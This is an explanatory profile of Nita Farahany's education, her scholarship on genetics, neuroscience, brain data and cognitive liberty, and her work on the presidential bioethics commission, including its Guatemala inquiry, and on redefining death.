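# Nita Farahany: education, career, works and public roles

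## Who is Nita Farahany, and how did she come to law and philosophy from genetics?

Nita A. Farahany is an American legal scholar and philosopher at Duke University, where she holds the Robinson O. Everett professorship in law and is also a professor of philosophy. She studies how discoveries in genetics and brain science bear on the law. She is best known for arguing that people need a legal right to control their own brains and mental experiences, an argument she made for general readers in her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*.

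Much of her recent work concerns neurotechnology, devices that record, interpret or change activity in the brain and nervous system. Some are surgical implants. Others are consumer headbands or earbuds, most of which use electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Neuroethics is the study of ethical questions raised by brain science, while bioethics covers biology and medicine more broadly.

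Farahany argues for a right to cognitive liberty, which she defined in an interview with the business magazine Dialogue as "our right to self-determination over our brain and mental experiences". It includes mental privacy, or protection against others reading or inferring what a person thinks or feels without permission. She gives the example of a guest who hates a friend's new orange couch but praises it anyway, and would rather not have a neon sign overhead announcing the lie. She does not want this privacy to be absolute. In her view, an employer with a good reason to measure fatigue could do so if it collected the data only for that purpose.

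### Early influences and degrees

Farahany was seven when she first read "Flowers for Algernon", Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse and a mentally disabled man, Charlie Gordon, who undergo the same experimental procedure to raise their intelligence. It works on both, and Gordon comes to outthink the scientists who operated on him. Then the mouse declines, and Gordon realizes that he will too. Farahany told Dialogue that she can probably trace both her passion for science and her concern for what technology does to the human mind to that book.

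Farahany attributes her interest in freedom of thought to being Iranian American. With her extended family in Iran, she could compare how freely people think and speak under more autocratic and more democratic governments, and how a religion imposed by rulers differs from one a person chooses. She gave this account as the author of a book about free thought, so it may make her path seem neater than it was. Her degrees do show that she studied science before law and philosophy.

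Farahany earned an AB (a bachelor's degree) in genetics, cell and developmental biology at Dartmouth College in 1998, according to her Duke University faculty profile, *Nita A. Farahany*. She then earned an ALM, a master's degree, in biology at Harvard. The profile gives no year for the ALM, but Spivey Consulting, a law school admissions firm that interviewed her in 2026, places it before her studies at Duke, so she earned it between 1998 and 2004.

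At Duke she earned a law degree (JD) and an MA in 2004, and a PhD in philosophy in 2006. Justia's lawyer directory entry, *Nita A. Farahany*, lists the MA as a philosophy degree too, and records that she received the JD with high honors and joined the Order of the Coif, an honor society for top law graduates. *Nita Farahany appointed to presidential Bioethics Commission*, a 2010 notice from Vanderbilt Law School, then her employer, gives the field of her doctorate more specifically as the philosophy of biology and jurisprudence (the theory of law).

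### The dissertation: genes, free will and criminal responsibility

Farahany called her dissertation "Rediscovering Criminal Responsibility Through Behavioral Genetics". Behavioral genetics is the study of how inherited differences contribute to differences in behavior. She told Spivey Consulting that the dissertation was about how genetics and neuroscience fit with philosophical ideas of free will, and with the way lawyers think about both.

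The closest published statement of her thinking at the time is *Genetics and Responsibility* (Farahany and Coleman 2006), an article she wrote with the Duke law professor James Coleman. It refers readers to the dissertation for a longer treatment of insanity and of diminished capacity, a partial excuse that a few states recognize. Although Farahany has two degrees in biology, she and Coleman argue that even if scientists could fairly infer from a man's genes that he was prone to crime, this would have little bearing on whether he is criminally responsible.

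In one of their cases, a defendant named Hill faced the death penalty. At sentencing, his lawyers argued that his aggressive impulses came from a genetic deficiency of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that medication he began taking after his arrest had curbed them. They said he did not deserve to die because the aggression had been beyond his control and doctors could treat it. One of the defense's three experts had a nervous breakdown on the witness stand. The jury sentenced Hill to death, and in 2003 a federal appeals court let the sentence stand without ruling on the merits of the genetic theory.

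Suppose Hill's lawyers had introduced the same evidence earlier, to contest his guilt. The prosecution has to prove a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, treats reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis as involuntary. Attacking somebody in a rage is none of these, whatever the attacker's serotonin level.

The prosecution must also prove mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the crime requires. Low serotonin might help explain a man's motive for killing, but the court asks whether he meant to kill. Farahany and Coleman cite Diane Bobo, a California mother who, according to an expert, was suffering from delusions when she killed her three children. The appeals court held that her reasons were irrelevant because the evidence showed that she had planned the killings and carried them out deliberately.

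For the remaining defenses, such as provocation and self-defense, jurors ask how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's circumstances. The reasonable person is not assumed to have an inborn short temper, so the genetic evidence is again irrelevant.

This reasoning depends on a distinction between two senses of free will. Theoretical free will, which philosophers and scientists dispute, is the ability to have acted otherwise, given all the causes at work on a person. Legal free will is a working presumption that people choose what they do. According to the article, courts adopted that presumption because a system of criminal law needs it, not because anyone had shown it to be true, so a discovery about genes does not refute it. The article allows one exception, proof that human beings are automatons, which it describes as extremely improbable.

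They also had scientific reasons for caution. Behavioral geneticists estimate heritability, the share of the differences within a population that is associated with genetic differences. For antisocial or criminal behavior, the estimates they cite range from 0.12 to 0.62. A heritability of 0.2 for aggression would mean that genetic differences accounted for a fifth of the variation in the group studied. It would not mean that genes produced a fifth of one man's aggression, let alone that they caused a particular assault. Farahany and her co-author chose not to rest their case on these limits because the science would keep changing.

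Others were more willing to use the science. The legal scholar Deborah Denno proposed defining a voluntary act as conduct subject to the individual's control, partly so that the definition could accommodate new research. In 2004 the Supreme Court of South Carolina sided with a prisoner named Von Dohlen. A psychologist had testified that the murder he committed was outside his conscious control, and the court found a reasonable probability that a jury with fuller evidence of his mental condition would have reached a different result. Farahany and Coleman reply that such claims would allow endless excuses based on human weakness. Their argument about fairness is weaker. They find it intuitive that one standard for everybody gives the most equal results, and then leave the matter to philosophers, but a defendant who finds self-control much harder than most people do could reasonably question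 whether that standard is equal.

Their argument covers only guilt. When sentencing, a court may consider the person as well as the act, and they leave open how much genes should count there. They warn defense lawyers that such evidence can backfire. In Idaho, a psychologist testified for Creech, a convicted murderer, that his violence probably had a biological component. The courts accepted this in his favor, but also let it support a finding that he had a "propensity to commit murder", which helped justify his death sentence.

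Early in this work, Farahany spent about two years reading books about free will. She told Faith & Leadership, an online magazine of Duke's divinity school, that she felt she could not go on without a personal account of what agency means. She concluded that people do not choose their inclinations but have agency over their actions, though some find it harder to exercise than others. A genetic test showed that she has a variant linked to a desire for sugar, but she still thinks she has a choice when somebody puts chocolate cake in front of her.

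By the time of that interview, Farahany was talking more about brains than genes, and more about punishment than guilt. She described a woman who had been a model citizen until she developed fits of rage and killed a visitor with a cinder block. Doctors found a large tumor pressing on her frontal lobe, and the rages stopped after they removed it. The court settled on second-degree murder instead of first-degree. Farahany did not say what the right sentence would have been, but she was comfortable with lawyers using such evidence to win compassion for a defendant, even while the science was young. Her tone was warmer than in the article, though she had already left room there for this kind of argument at sentencing.

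Farahany told Spivey Consulting that moving from genes to brains was natural, since anyone who asks how genes affect behavior soon has to ask about the brain. She turned to artificial intelligence later, because genetics and neuroscience had both come to depend on it to analyze their data.

### From clerk to professor

Farahany spent 2004–05 as a law clerk to Judge Judith W. Rogers of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, one of the federal courts just below the Supreme Court. Clerks research cases and help draft opinions, usually for a year or two, and many American law professors start their careers as clerks.

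Farahany went to Vanderbilt University in Nashville to finish her dissertation, and planned to leave after a year to practice law, she told Duke's student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. But she found that she loved research and teaching, and stayed long enough to get tenure.

According to Justia, Farahany's first post at Vanderbilt was as fellow and instructor in law, from August 2005 to August 2006. In *Foreword*, her introduction to a journal issue on genetics and criminal law, Farahany (2006) gave the same rank and added that she would become an assistant professor that August. She was still an assistant professor, of law and philosophy, in April 2009, when the university posted a video about her first book titled *Turning science fiction into legal reality* (2009). A year later, the university called her an associate professor in *Vanderbilt law professor set to join White House commission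 on bioethical issues* (2010), which announced that President Obama planned to appoint her.

In 2011 she was the Leah Kaplan Visiting Professor of Human Rights at Stanford Law School. She returned to Duke as professor of law in 2012, eight years after earning her law degree there.

Duke University lists Farahany as professor of philosophy from 2013 to 2017 and again from 2021 to the present. Short biographies tend to omit this gap and call her a professor "of law and philosophy" throughout. The introductory text of her Duke profile also applies that phrase to her Everett chair, but the same text still describes her 2023 book as forthcoming. The dated list of appointments on that page is the better guide, and it lists the chair under the law school alone.

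### The Robinson O. Everett chair

An endowed chair is a professorship supported by income from donated money, usually named after a donor or someone the donors wanted to honor. The holder gains prestige and often a research budget. Duke calls its senior chairs distinguished professorships.

Robinson O. Everett (1928–2009) came from Durham and graduated from Harvard at 19. The Duke Chronicle (2009) reported in its obituary that he became the youngest person ever to teach at Duke's law school when he was 22. He served on its faculty for 51 years and was still grading his spring courses when he died. He was also chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the civilian court that reviews military courts' judgments, and he founded Duke's Center on Law, Ethics and National Security. He taught criminal law and sentencing, among other subjects, and Farahany's own work began in those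 two areas.

Shortly before Everett died, the law school's dean, David Levi, told him about the plan to name a professorship after him, and Everett was very pleased. According to Duke Law School, the Duke Endowment contributed $1.25 million in matching funds, and dozens of graduates and friends gave the rest. The professorship must go to a distinguished legal scholar who will teach Duke undergraduates as well as law students.

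Farahany has held the chair since July 1, 2020. She was one of 29 Duke professors, three of them in law, whose new titles the provost announced that spring (Duke Today, *Duke Awards 29 University Distinguished Professorships*, 2020). Candidates must have a substantial record of intellectual achievement and rank among the leading thinkers in their field (Duke Law Magazine, 2020). Law professors who already held such chairs recommended her, and Kerry Abrams, Levi's successor as dean, nominated her.

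## What are her main works, and what do they argue?

### Genes and guilt

Farahany and James Coleman edited *The Impact of Behavioral Genetics on the Criminal Law*, a 2006 double issue of the journal Law and Contemporary Problems that included their own article on genes and responsibility. Some defendants in that article argued that they had inherited a predisposition to addiction, so their drinking or drug use was involuntary, and so was whatever they did under the influence. Farahany and Coleman answered with People v. Decina, a 1956 New York case in which an epileptic driver had a seizure and killed four children. Although Decina was unconscious at the time, the court held him responsible because he had known he might have a seizure and had chosen to drive. Similarly, someone who knows he is prone to addiction makes his choice when he takes the drug. The comparison works less well for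 someone who learned of the predisposition only after he was addicted.

Several articles from the issue, including one on whether genes can predict who will be violent and one on race and stigma, reappeared in *The Impact of Behavioral Sciences on Criminal Law* (2009), which Farahany edited alone. Deborah Denno, whose broader definition of a voluntary act Farahany and Coleman had rejected, contributed a survey of court cases from 1994 to 2007. Farahany again wrote with Coleman, and the title of their chapter, *Genetics, Neuroscience, and Criminal Responsibility*, included neuroscience, which the title of their 2006 article had not.

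By then she was also writing about what governments might do with brain science. In a 2008 op-ed, *The government is trying to wrap its mind around yours*, she asked whether remote neural monitoring combined with video analysis could have prevented the shootings at Virginia Tech and Northern Illinois University and, if so, whether it should be allowed. Shen (2013) later complained that too much talk of *1984* and *Minority Report* could leave the legal debate "untethered from scientific reality". His example was another author's article, which compared brain scans to Orwell's Thought Police, but the same criticism could be made of Farahany's op-ed. It applies less to her next two articles, because in them she mostly asks what existing law would permit if the technology worked.

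### The two articles of 2012

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Traditionally, these involved police entering a house or taking somebody's papers. Courts tended to treat the information in electronic files and messages as the content of a closed container. In *Searching Secrets*, Farahany (2012) objected that this comparison leads courts to consider only whether the information was hidden, and to give no weight to the information itself.

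She suggested intellectual property law as a better comparison. Copyright gives authors exclusive rights in what they create, including the right not to disclose it, so it matters who produced the information as well as where they kept it. She found that this fits the direction of the case law, in which courts have demanded stronger reasons for searching some kinds of information than others. But *Searching Secrets* also argues that a law protecting authorship leaves automatic information exposed, such as the GPS trail of a person's car or the signals the brain gives off, because nobody composes it. Farahany regarded this as a defect in the law. The Supreme Court has since strengthened protection for location data, holding in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get records of where a person's phone has been.

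The companion article, *Incriminating Thoughts* (Farahany, 2012), is about the privilege against self-incrimination, the Fifth Amendment rule that nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In Schmerber v. California (1966), the Supreme Court limited the privilege to testimony, so police may take a suspect's blood but may not make him talk. A recording of brain activity is hard to classify under this rule because it is physical evidence but may also reveal what a suspect knows. Farahany proposed four categories of evidence instead of two.

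She applied them to a hypothetical murder. A home security camera films a woman fighting a masked man and hitting him hard on the back of the head. A second masked man comes in and kills her with a hammer. The police correctly suspect that her husband was one of the two men, but he says nothing when questioned.

| Category | What it includes | What the police might seek from the husband | Does the privilege cover it? |
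|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Physical characteristics | A brain scan showing an injury where the woman struck her attacker | No |
| Automatic | Responses without conscious processing | His emotional reaction to a photograph of his wife | No |
| Memorialized | Memories, papers, photographs | His written or stored memories of the night | Not if he recorded them voluntarily |
| Uttered | Answers, whether spoken or silent | His brain's responses to their questions | Yes, if the police compel them |

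The last column follows from what Farahany calls the excuse model of the privilege. Without a right to silence, a guilty suspect would have to lie, refuse to answer and be punished for contempt, or incriminate himself. The privilege excuses him from that choice. He faces no such choice over an old head injury or a flash of fear at a photograph, so the excuse does not apply.

Memory is the most troubling category. Courts already let prosecutors use a diary that a suspect wrote voluntarily. If a machine could extract the husband's memory of the night without his answering anything, the same reasoning would seem to let prosecutors use it too.

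In the article, Farahany predicted that the Constitution mostly would not protect brain data. She thought the excuse model described the law well but was too weak once the police could get around a suspect's silence, and she doubted that other constitutional guarantees would provide the missing protection, which she called cognitive liberty.

Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia were already writing about cognitive liberty in the early 2000s, and Boire argued that people could no longer discuss freedom of thought without considering the connection between thoughts and brains. Halliburton's *Letting Katz out of the Bag* connected cognitive freedom with the Fourth Amendment, and Fox's *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control* (2009) argued that the right to silence protects a suspect's control over his own thoughts. Farahany says that she first proposed cognitive liberty in 2012,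 but this is true only of her own version. Her distinctive contribution in these articles was to classify evidence, which let her explain which kinds of brain data the law would leave unprotected and why.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *A Modest Defense of Mind Reading*, argued that evidence is testimonial only if it involves a communicative act by the suspect. Some mind-reading devices would involve no such act, so the police could use them. This is close to Farahany's prediction about automatic evidence, but Brennan-Marquez, unlike Farahany, considers the exposure acceptable. Roth (2024), writing in the Cornell Law Review about how to challenge government searches of the brain, started from Farahany's two articles.

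In 2025 Farahany applied her categories to phones in *The Thumb the Thought and the Fifth*, an essay for the legal outlet CAFE. Two federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether police could make suspects unlock phones with their thumbs. In United States v. Payne, California officers grabbed a man's thumb and pressed it to a phone he had already said was his. The Ninth Circuit found no Fifth Amendment violation because this took no mental effort from him. In United States v. Brown, an FBI agent ordered a defendant to unlock his phone with his thumb, and the D.C. Circuit found that by doing so he had communicated that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it. On Farahany's reading, both courts could be right, because Payne's thumb was identifying evidence, while the defendant in Brown had to draw on a memory and then in effect utter it.

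The essay then discusses a Meta wristband that translates signals at the wrist into commands for a device. Farahany called what it reads "pure thought". This is an overstatement, since the Meta description she quotes refers to signals from muscle activity. She argued more convincingly that if courts protect only acts that take mental exertion, people will lose protection as their devices become easier to use.

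### How defendants use brain science

During the same period, Farahany counted judicial opinions that discussed a defendant's use of neuroscience or behavioral genetics. Some 20 law students and undergraduates helped her search for them, according to Scientific American's *My Brain Made Me Pull the Trigger*. She published the results as *Neuroscience and Behavioral Genetics in US Criminal Law* (2016).

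The study covered 1,585 opinions issued between 2005 and 2012, 250 of them in 2012. By her estimate, defendants introduced such evidence in 5% of murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials that year. They increasingly used it to argue that they were not competent, that their trial lawyers had failed them, or that they deserved a lighter sentence. Most often, they sought less punishment by arguing that they were more impulsive than other people. She and Coleman had allowed for such arguments in 2006.

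She and Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, later extended the count in *Neuroscience and the Criminal Justice System* (2019). They found more than 2,800 opinions from 2005 to 2015. Scientific American's *Is “Neurolaw” Coming Soon to a Courtroom Near You?* reports that about 20% of the defendants got some favorable outcome. This measure is generous because it includes extra time to file paperwork as well as new hearings and reversals.

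The counts are also based on written opinions. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019) point out in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* that few criminal cases go to trial and fewer still reach an appeals court that writes an opinion, so the sample may not be representative even of trials. This makes the percentages harder to trust than the upward trend.

Aono and her co-authors also review a separate study by Denno of 553 cases from 1992 to 2012, which suggests when neuroscientific evidence makes a difference. In just over half of the cases, the defendant claimed that his lawyer had been ineffective. About 28% of those claims succeeded, nearly always because the lawyer had handled neuroscientific evidence inadequately. By comparison, only 4% of all ineffective-assistance claims in California succeeded over a ten-year period. Part of the difference is probably because Denno's defendants were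 more likely than most to have something wrong with their brains, but defense lawyers now take a risk if they ignore neuroscientific evidence.

### Experiments with brain tissue

Besides her work on courts, Farahany has written about the ethics of brain research. "The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue", a commentary published in Nature in 2018, came from a workshop at Duke in May 2017. She wrote it with Greely and 15 others, many of them neuroscientists. It concerns organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells), living tissue surgeons have removed from patients, and animals with transplanted human brain cells. Scientists need such models because they cannot do most experiments on living people. But the more closely a model resembles a working brain, the more useful it is and the harder it becomes to rule out that it feels something. The group did not think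 the organoids of the time were conscious, but they wanted researchers to agree on rules early, including what would count as a sign of sentience and what to tell the people who donate the cells.

### *The Battle for Your Brain* and cognitive liberty

The two 2012 articles treat the state as the threat, and *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) adds employers and technology companies. Farahany summarized her evidence in a conversation with Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, published under the book's title (Grimm and Farahany 2024). Some employers use brain sensors to track fatigue, attention, boredom or engagement, and some governments use them to interrogate criminal suspects. Headbands, hard hats and baseball caps can contain these sensors.

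In one of her more alarming examples, Farahany told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, about reports that workers in China who had to wear EEG headsets were shown communist messages while the headsets recorded their reactions. She presented such recordings as evidence that a state could collect and use against people. The example does not show that any worker suffered because of a reaction.

Farahany acknowledged to Grimm that brain sensing was not yet happening on a wide scale. Her case depends more on her forecast that sensors in earbuds and watches will replace the mouse and keyboard. People would then give commands by thinking "left" or "swipe", and the company behind the device would receive their brain data all day, even if they had never wanted a brain sensor.

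Her answer is a right with two sides. People should be free to learn about and change their own brains, and others should not be free to do it for them. She divides it into three:

- **Self-determination** covers what people do to their own minds, from drinking a glass of wine to going to law school. It also includes access to information about one's own brain. International law already knows self-determination, mainly as a right of peoples. Farahany wants it to belong to individuals as well.
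- **Mental privacy** builds on the existing human right to privacy, which no treaty explicitly extends to the mind.
- **Freedom of thought** protects against the interception, manipulation or punishment of thoughts themselves. It is a human right too, though courts and governments have applied it mostly to religion and belief.

She treats freedom of thought as an absolute right but limits it to what someone is literally thinking or picturing. Mental privacy is much broader and includes tiredness, stress and attention, which other people sometimes have a good claim to know about. Bus passengers, for example, have an interest in knowing whether the driver is falling asleep. She therefore treats mental privacy as a relative right, which a court or legislature can weigh against society's interests. An absolute right would forbid even the fatigue monitoring she accepts.

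This is in tension with something else she told Grimm. When he asked about Dobbs v. Jackson, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, she replied that cognitive liberty was easier to defend because one person's right takes nothing from another's. That may be true between two users of the same headband, but it is less true of the driver and the passengers, which is why she needed a relative right.

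Critics can reasonably say that consumer devices decode much less than this suggests. Farahany partly agrees. She told Grimm that consumer EEG was very reliable for states such as fatigue and relaxation but less good at words and images, and she told The Record that simple sensors would not decode every thought. But she expected them to decode much more than emotions, because an EEG can register how somebody responds to a prompt. For example, a worker's reaction to a slogan may be revealing even if the device can't translate it into words.

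She also said that she had been careful in the book to deny that this was mind reading, but no longer thought the denial was true. She changed her mind because of a study that used GPT-1, an early language model, to decode whole passages. This appears to be a 2023 study by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. To train the decoder, volunteers each spent about 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, a room-sized machine that tracks blood flow in the brain. They could defeat the decoder by thinking of something else. The study is good evidence that brain activity contains recoverable language, but it provides little evidence about whether earbuds could recover it.

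Another objection is that people already have the rights they need. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that new human rights for the brain would add to an already inflated list, though he was criticizing a rival set of "neurorights" proposals. The objection applies less to Farahany's approach than to most, because she mainly wants courts and human rights bodies to interpret existing rights more broadly. For the United States, she can also point to her 2012 articles, in which she examined the two most relevant constitutional amendments and concluded that neither was likely to be enough.

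She does not expect companies to comply out of goodwill. She argues that Apple could build cognitive liberty into its products fairly easily because it does not depend on selling attention to advertisers. Meta does, so she would use tax incentives and public investment to change its interests, and a legal right to mental privacy that customers cannot give up simply by using the product.

### From brains to artificial intelligence

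The brain research that Farahany followed came to depend on AI, for example to interpret EEG recordings. EEG sensors also pick up blinks, nods and muscle twitches, which used to drown out the signal from the brain. Newer algorithms can recognize a twitch and use it as another clue to what the person is doing. Language models help by predicting likely words. A system trained on Stephen Hawking's writings would complete "black" as "black hole", she told Grimm, while one with information about her might complete it as *Black Mirror*, the television series.

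Her work then expanded to include AI itself, because recommendation algorithms can influence what people think without any sensor. She sees labels on AI-generated content as a gain for cognitive liberty, along with an EU law that led TikTok and Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. As a result, the concept has become very broad, covering headbands, social media feeds and chatbots, and legislators cannot use it alone to determine where persuasion turns into manipulation.

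### From neural data to cognitive biometric data

*Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) offers lawmakers a more precise argument about brain sensors and similar devices. Since 2018, at least a dozen countries, regions and international bodies have proposed or adopted rules on mental privacy, most of them limited to "neural data" taken directly from the nervous system. The paper argues that the rules should not be limited to such data. Patrick Magee worked with Farahany at Duke, and Marcello Ienca is an ethicist in Munich who proposed new rights for the brain in 2017.

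Colorado is their clearest example. In 2024 its legislature called neural data extremely sensitive because it can reveal mental states and emotions. Eye-tracking data can reveal them too, but after lobbying, the law covered other biological data only when a company uses it to identify somebody. If brain data from an EEG headband and eye-tracking data from a virtual reality headset both show that a customer is anxious, only the headband's data gets the special protection.

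Magee and colleagues argue that the law should protect cognitive biometric data. They define this as neural data and other data from biometric technology and biosensors that could be used to infer mental states such as thoughts, emotions and intentions. A version of this definition also appears in the first draft of a UNESCO recommendation that Ienca and Farahany helped write.

They also read the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, headsets and fitness trackers. Nine said they share de-identified or aggregate data with third parties, and none of the others that collect biometric data clearly ruled this out. Only Magic Leap guaranteed that biometric information stays on its device by default. The companies may not do everything their policies allow.

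For places without adequate law, the paper proposes a minimum standard taken from existing privacy statutes. Companies would have to get explicit consent, collect only what a stated purpose requires, let people see, correct and delete their data, and keep it secure. In a survey of 23 jurisdictions, 17 already had the consent rule in some form and at least 22 had each of the others, so the proposal is less radical than its vocabulary suggests. The paper goes further on design, where it calls for devices to process raw data locally or encrypt it end to end by default.

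They anticipate the objection that such a broad category would be hard to legislate for, and reply that laws on identification are already vague in the same way and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful cases. Regulators would have a lot to decide, since almost any heart-rate reading could support some inference about mood. The paper also names social media activity as a source of inferences about mental states, but the definition excludes people's posts because they do not come from a biosensor. Ienca had earlier worked with a wider term, "mental data", that would include them. He and his co-authors chose the narrower one here because a legislature can more easily write it into law.

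## What has she done on public commissions and law-drafting bodies?

### The Obama bioethics commission

Farahany was still at Vanderbilt when President Obama appointed her to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues in 2010. She served until 2017. Obama had created the commission in November 2009 to replace George W. Bush's council on bioethics. According to *President's Council on Bioethics*, a page by the German bioethics center DRZE, Bush's council was supposed to lay out opposing positions without settling on one, while Obama asked for practical policy advice.

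Amy Gutmann, a political scientist and then president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission, and James Wagner, the president of Emory University, was vice chair. In 2011 it had 13 members, most of them doctors, scientists or ethicists. Farahany and Anita Allen of the University of Pennsylvania were the only members with law degrees, and both were also professors of philosophy. The members heard from experts and the public at open meetings, staff researched the subject, and the commission then published a report to the U.S. president. It had no power to make rules or punish anybody. *Digital Archive of the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*, the Georgetown University library's page on its collection of the commission's papers, describes it as an advisory panel.

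The commission published ten reports:

| Date | Subject | Main conclusion or advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Synthetic biology | The federal government should oversee it more closely |
| September 2011 | US experiments in Guatemala in the 1940s | The researchers grossly violated ethics |
| December 2011 | Protecting people who take part in research | 14 changes, including better tracking of publicly funded studies |
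| October 2012 | Whole genome sequencing | Its medical promise depends on respect for privacy |
| March 2013 | Testing emergency medicines on children | The government must take several more steps before any anthrax vaccine trial with children |
| December 2013 | Incidental findings | Doctors, researchers and testing companies should plan for unexpected discoveries and warn people about them |
| May 2014 | Neuroscience research (*Gray Matters*, volume 1) | Scientists should build ethics in from the start |
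| February 2015 | Ebola | Seven recommendations on planning for epidemics |
| March 2015 | Neuroscience and society (*Gray Matters*, volume 2) | 14 recommendations, including caution about brain evidence in court |
| May 2016 | Public debate and education in bioethics | Eight recommendations |

### The Guatemala inquiry

On October 1, 2010, Obama telephoned the president of Guatemala to apologize for experiments that American government doctors had conducted in the country from 1946 to 1948. He then asked the commission to find out what had happened. The historian Susan Reverby had come across the records in 2003 at the University of Pittsburgh, in papers donated by John Cutler, the doctor who directed the experiments.

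Cutler's team was looking for better ways to prevent syphilis, gonorrhea and chancroid. During the Second World War, a leading American specialist had expected the armed forces to lose seven million working days a year to gonorrhea alone. In Guatemala, the researchers deliberately exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to one or more of the diseases, according to the commission's report, *“Ethically Impossible” STD Research in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948* (2011). In some experiments, they used sex workers to transmit the disease, after deliberately infecting most of these women. They documented some form of treatment for only 678 of the 1,308. They also ran diagnostic tests, some involving spinal punctures, on 5,128 people, including children and leprosy patients. The testing continued until 1953.

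Stephen Hauser, a neurologist on the commission, said at a public meeting that at least 83 of the people exposed had died, but that there was not enough evidence to confirm that the experiments had killed them (Common Dreams, 2011).

The staff searched nine archives, and the commission reviewed more than 125,000 pages of records. It also asked the Guatemalan government for documents but received none. The commission warned readers that much of the evidence came from accounts Cutler wrote years afterwards, some of them inaccurate or incomplete.

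The commission's best evidence that the researchers violated the standards of the 1940s was an earlier experiment by many of the same doctors. In 1943 and 1944 they had exposed inmates of a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, to gonorrhea. Officials approved that study on the condition that the doctors used only volunteers, and the head of the government's medical research committee wanted signed statements from men who understood the risks. The doctors therefore knew about consent when they ignored it in Guatemala. In April 1947, when Cutler's team was about to inject people with live syphilis germs, the science editor of The New York Times wrote that doing so would be "ethically impossible." The commission took the title of its report from that remark.

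The commission concluded that the researchers and the officials behind them were morally blameworthy, but it could not compensate anybody. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by victims against American officials in 2012. Farahany shares credit for the commission's findings with its 12 other members, and the University of Virginia credits one of its philosophers, John Arras, with helping to lead the inquiry.

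### *Gray Matters*

The two volumes of *Gray Matters* were much closer to Farahany's own field. In April 2013 the White House announced the BRAIN Initiative, a program to develop new tools for studying the brain, and Obama asked the commission to review the ethics of such research.

The first volume recommended that funders and research institutions integrate ethics into research early and explicitly, evaluate different ways of doing so, teach ethics together with science at every level, and put people with ethical expertise on advisory and review bodies. The Society for Neuroscience (2014) summarized these four recommendations for its members in *Presidential Commission Releases Study of Bioethical Issues Related to BRAIN Initiative*.

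The second volume took up three disputed subjects, according to *Bioethics Commission Chaired by Penn's Gutmann Focuses on Critical Neuroscience Issues*, from the university Gutmann led. On cognitive enhancement, the commission gave priority to treating neurological disorders and to studying low-technology ways to keep brains healthy. On consent, it wanted researchers to include people whose capacity to consent is impaired, with safeguards, because excluding them would make it harder to study the conditions that cause the impairment. On the law, it warned against overstating neuroscientific evidence or relying on it too much in the legal system. It also recommended that the BRAIN Initiative fund an independent group to work on such questions.

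Farahany was making a similar point about the courts in her own name. In a keynote lecture to the world's largest neuroscience conference, she criticized lawyers' use of flimsy evidence and misread studies, and called for crash courses in neuroscience for judges, according to *Judges should enrol in Neuroscience 101, says US bioethicist*, on the news site BioEdge. She drew on her own count of judicial opinions, which was not part of the commission's work. In a later interview, BioEdge called her a co-author of *Gray Matters*, a description that fits every member of the commission.

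The commission last met in August 2016, and its mandate expired the following year. Clinton, Bush and Obama each had a national bioethics commission, but nobody has created another since. Law professors Susan Wolf and Alta Charo led a group that included members of all three commissions and called for a new one. In their letter, which the National Academies posted, they complained that the government was making important decisions without advice from such a body.

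### Advising research and defense agencies

Farahany has also advised several federal agencies. According to Duke University, by 2022 she sat on the advisory council of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Such councils give grant applications a second review after scientists have scored them, so this post gave her more direct influence over funding than the presidential commission had.

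She also advised the NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative on ethical, legal and social questions, as well as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, including work on brain-computer interfaces. At the National Academies, which advise the government on science, she belonged to a forum on neuroscience and a standing committee on biotechnology and national security. Advisers in these roles can raise objections but cannot stop a project.

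### Testimony on facial recognition

In July 2012 Farahany testified on facial recognition before a Senate subcommittee on privacy chaired by Al Franken. She said that police do not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they scan someone's face in a public place without stopping or touching him, because he has already shown his face to the world. Her description of existing law fits her articles of that year, in which physical characteristics get the least protection. At the same hearing, Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Congress to limit the collection of facial recognition data. Congress passed no facial recognition law as a result of the hearing.

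### Redefining death

The Uniform Law Commission has more influence over what becomes law. Its members, whom the states appoint, draft model statutes for state legislatures. These have no force until a legislature enacts them, but some have been adopted almost everywhere, including the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which an earlier presidential bioethics commission endorsed in 1981. The act treats a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

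Farahany was the reporter for the committee that studied revising this act, and then for the one that tried to draft a new text. A reporter is the scholar who writes the draft that a committee debates.

The main difficulty was that doctors do not test for the loss of all brain functions. They check that the patient is in a coma, has no reflexes controlled by the brain stem, and does not try to breathe. Some patients who meet these criteria still have a working hypothalamus, the part of the brain that helps regulate hormones, so they are not dead on a literal reading of the act. Some participants wanted to change the law to match what doctors do. Others thought this would let doctors declare living people dead, and preferred to change the tests or leave the law alone.

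They also disagreed about replacing "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss of circulation is permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody is going to try to reverse it. Doctors use this standard in practice when they recover organs a few minutes after a donor's heart stops, even though resuscitation might have restarted the heart. A third dispute was over whether doctors should need the family's consent before testing for brain death, and what they should do when a patient's religion rejects the idea of brain death. New Jersey already exempts people with religious objections, and many doctors did not want other states to copy it.

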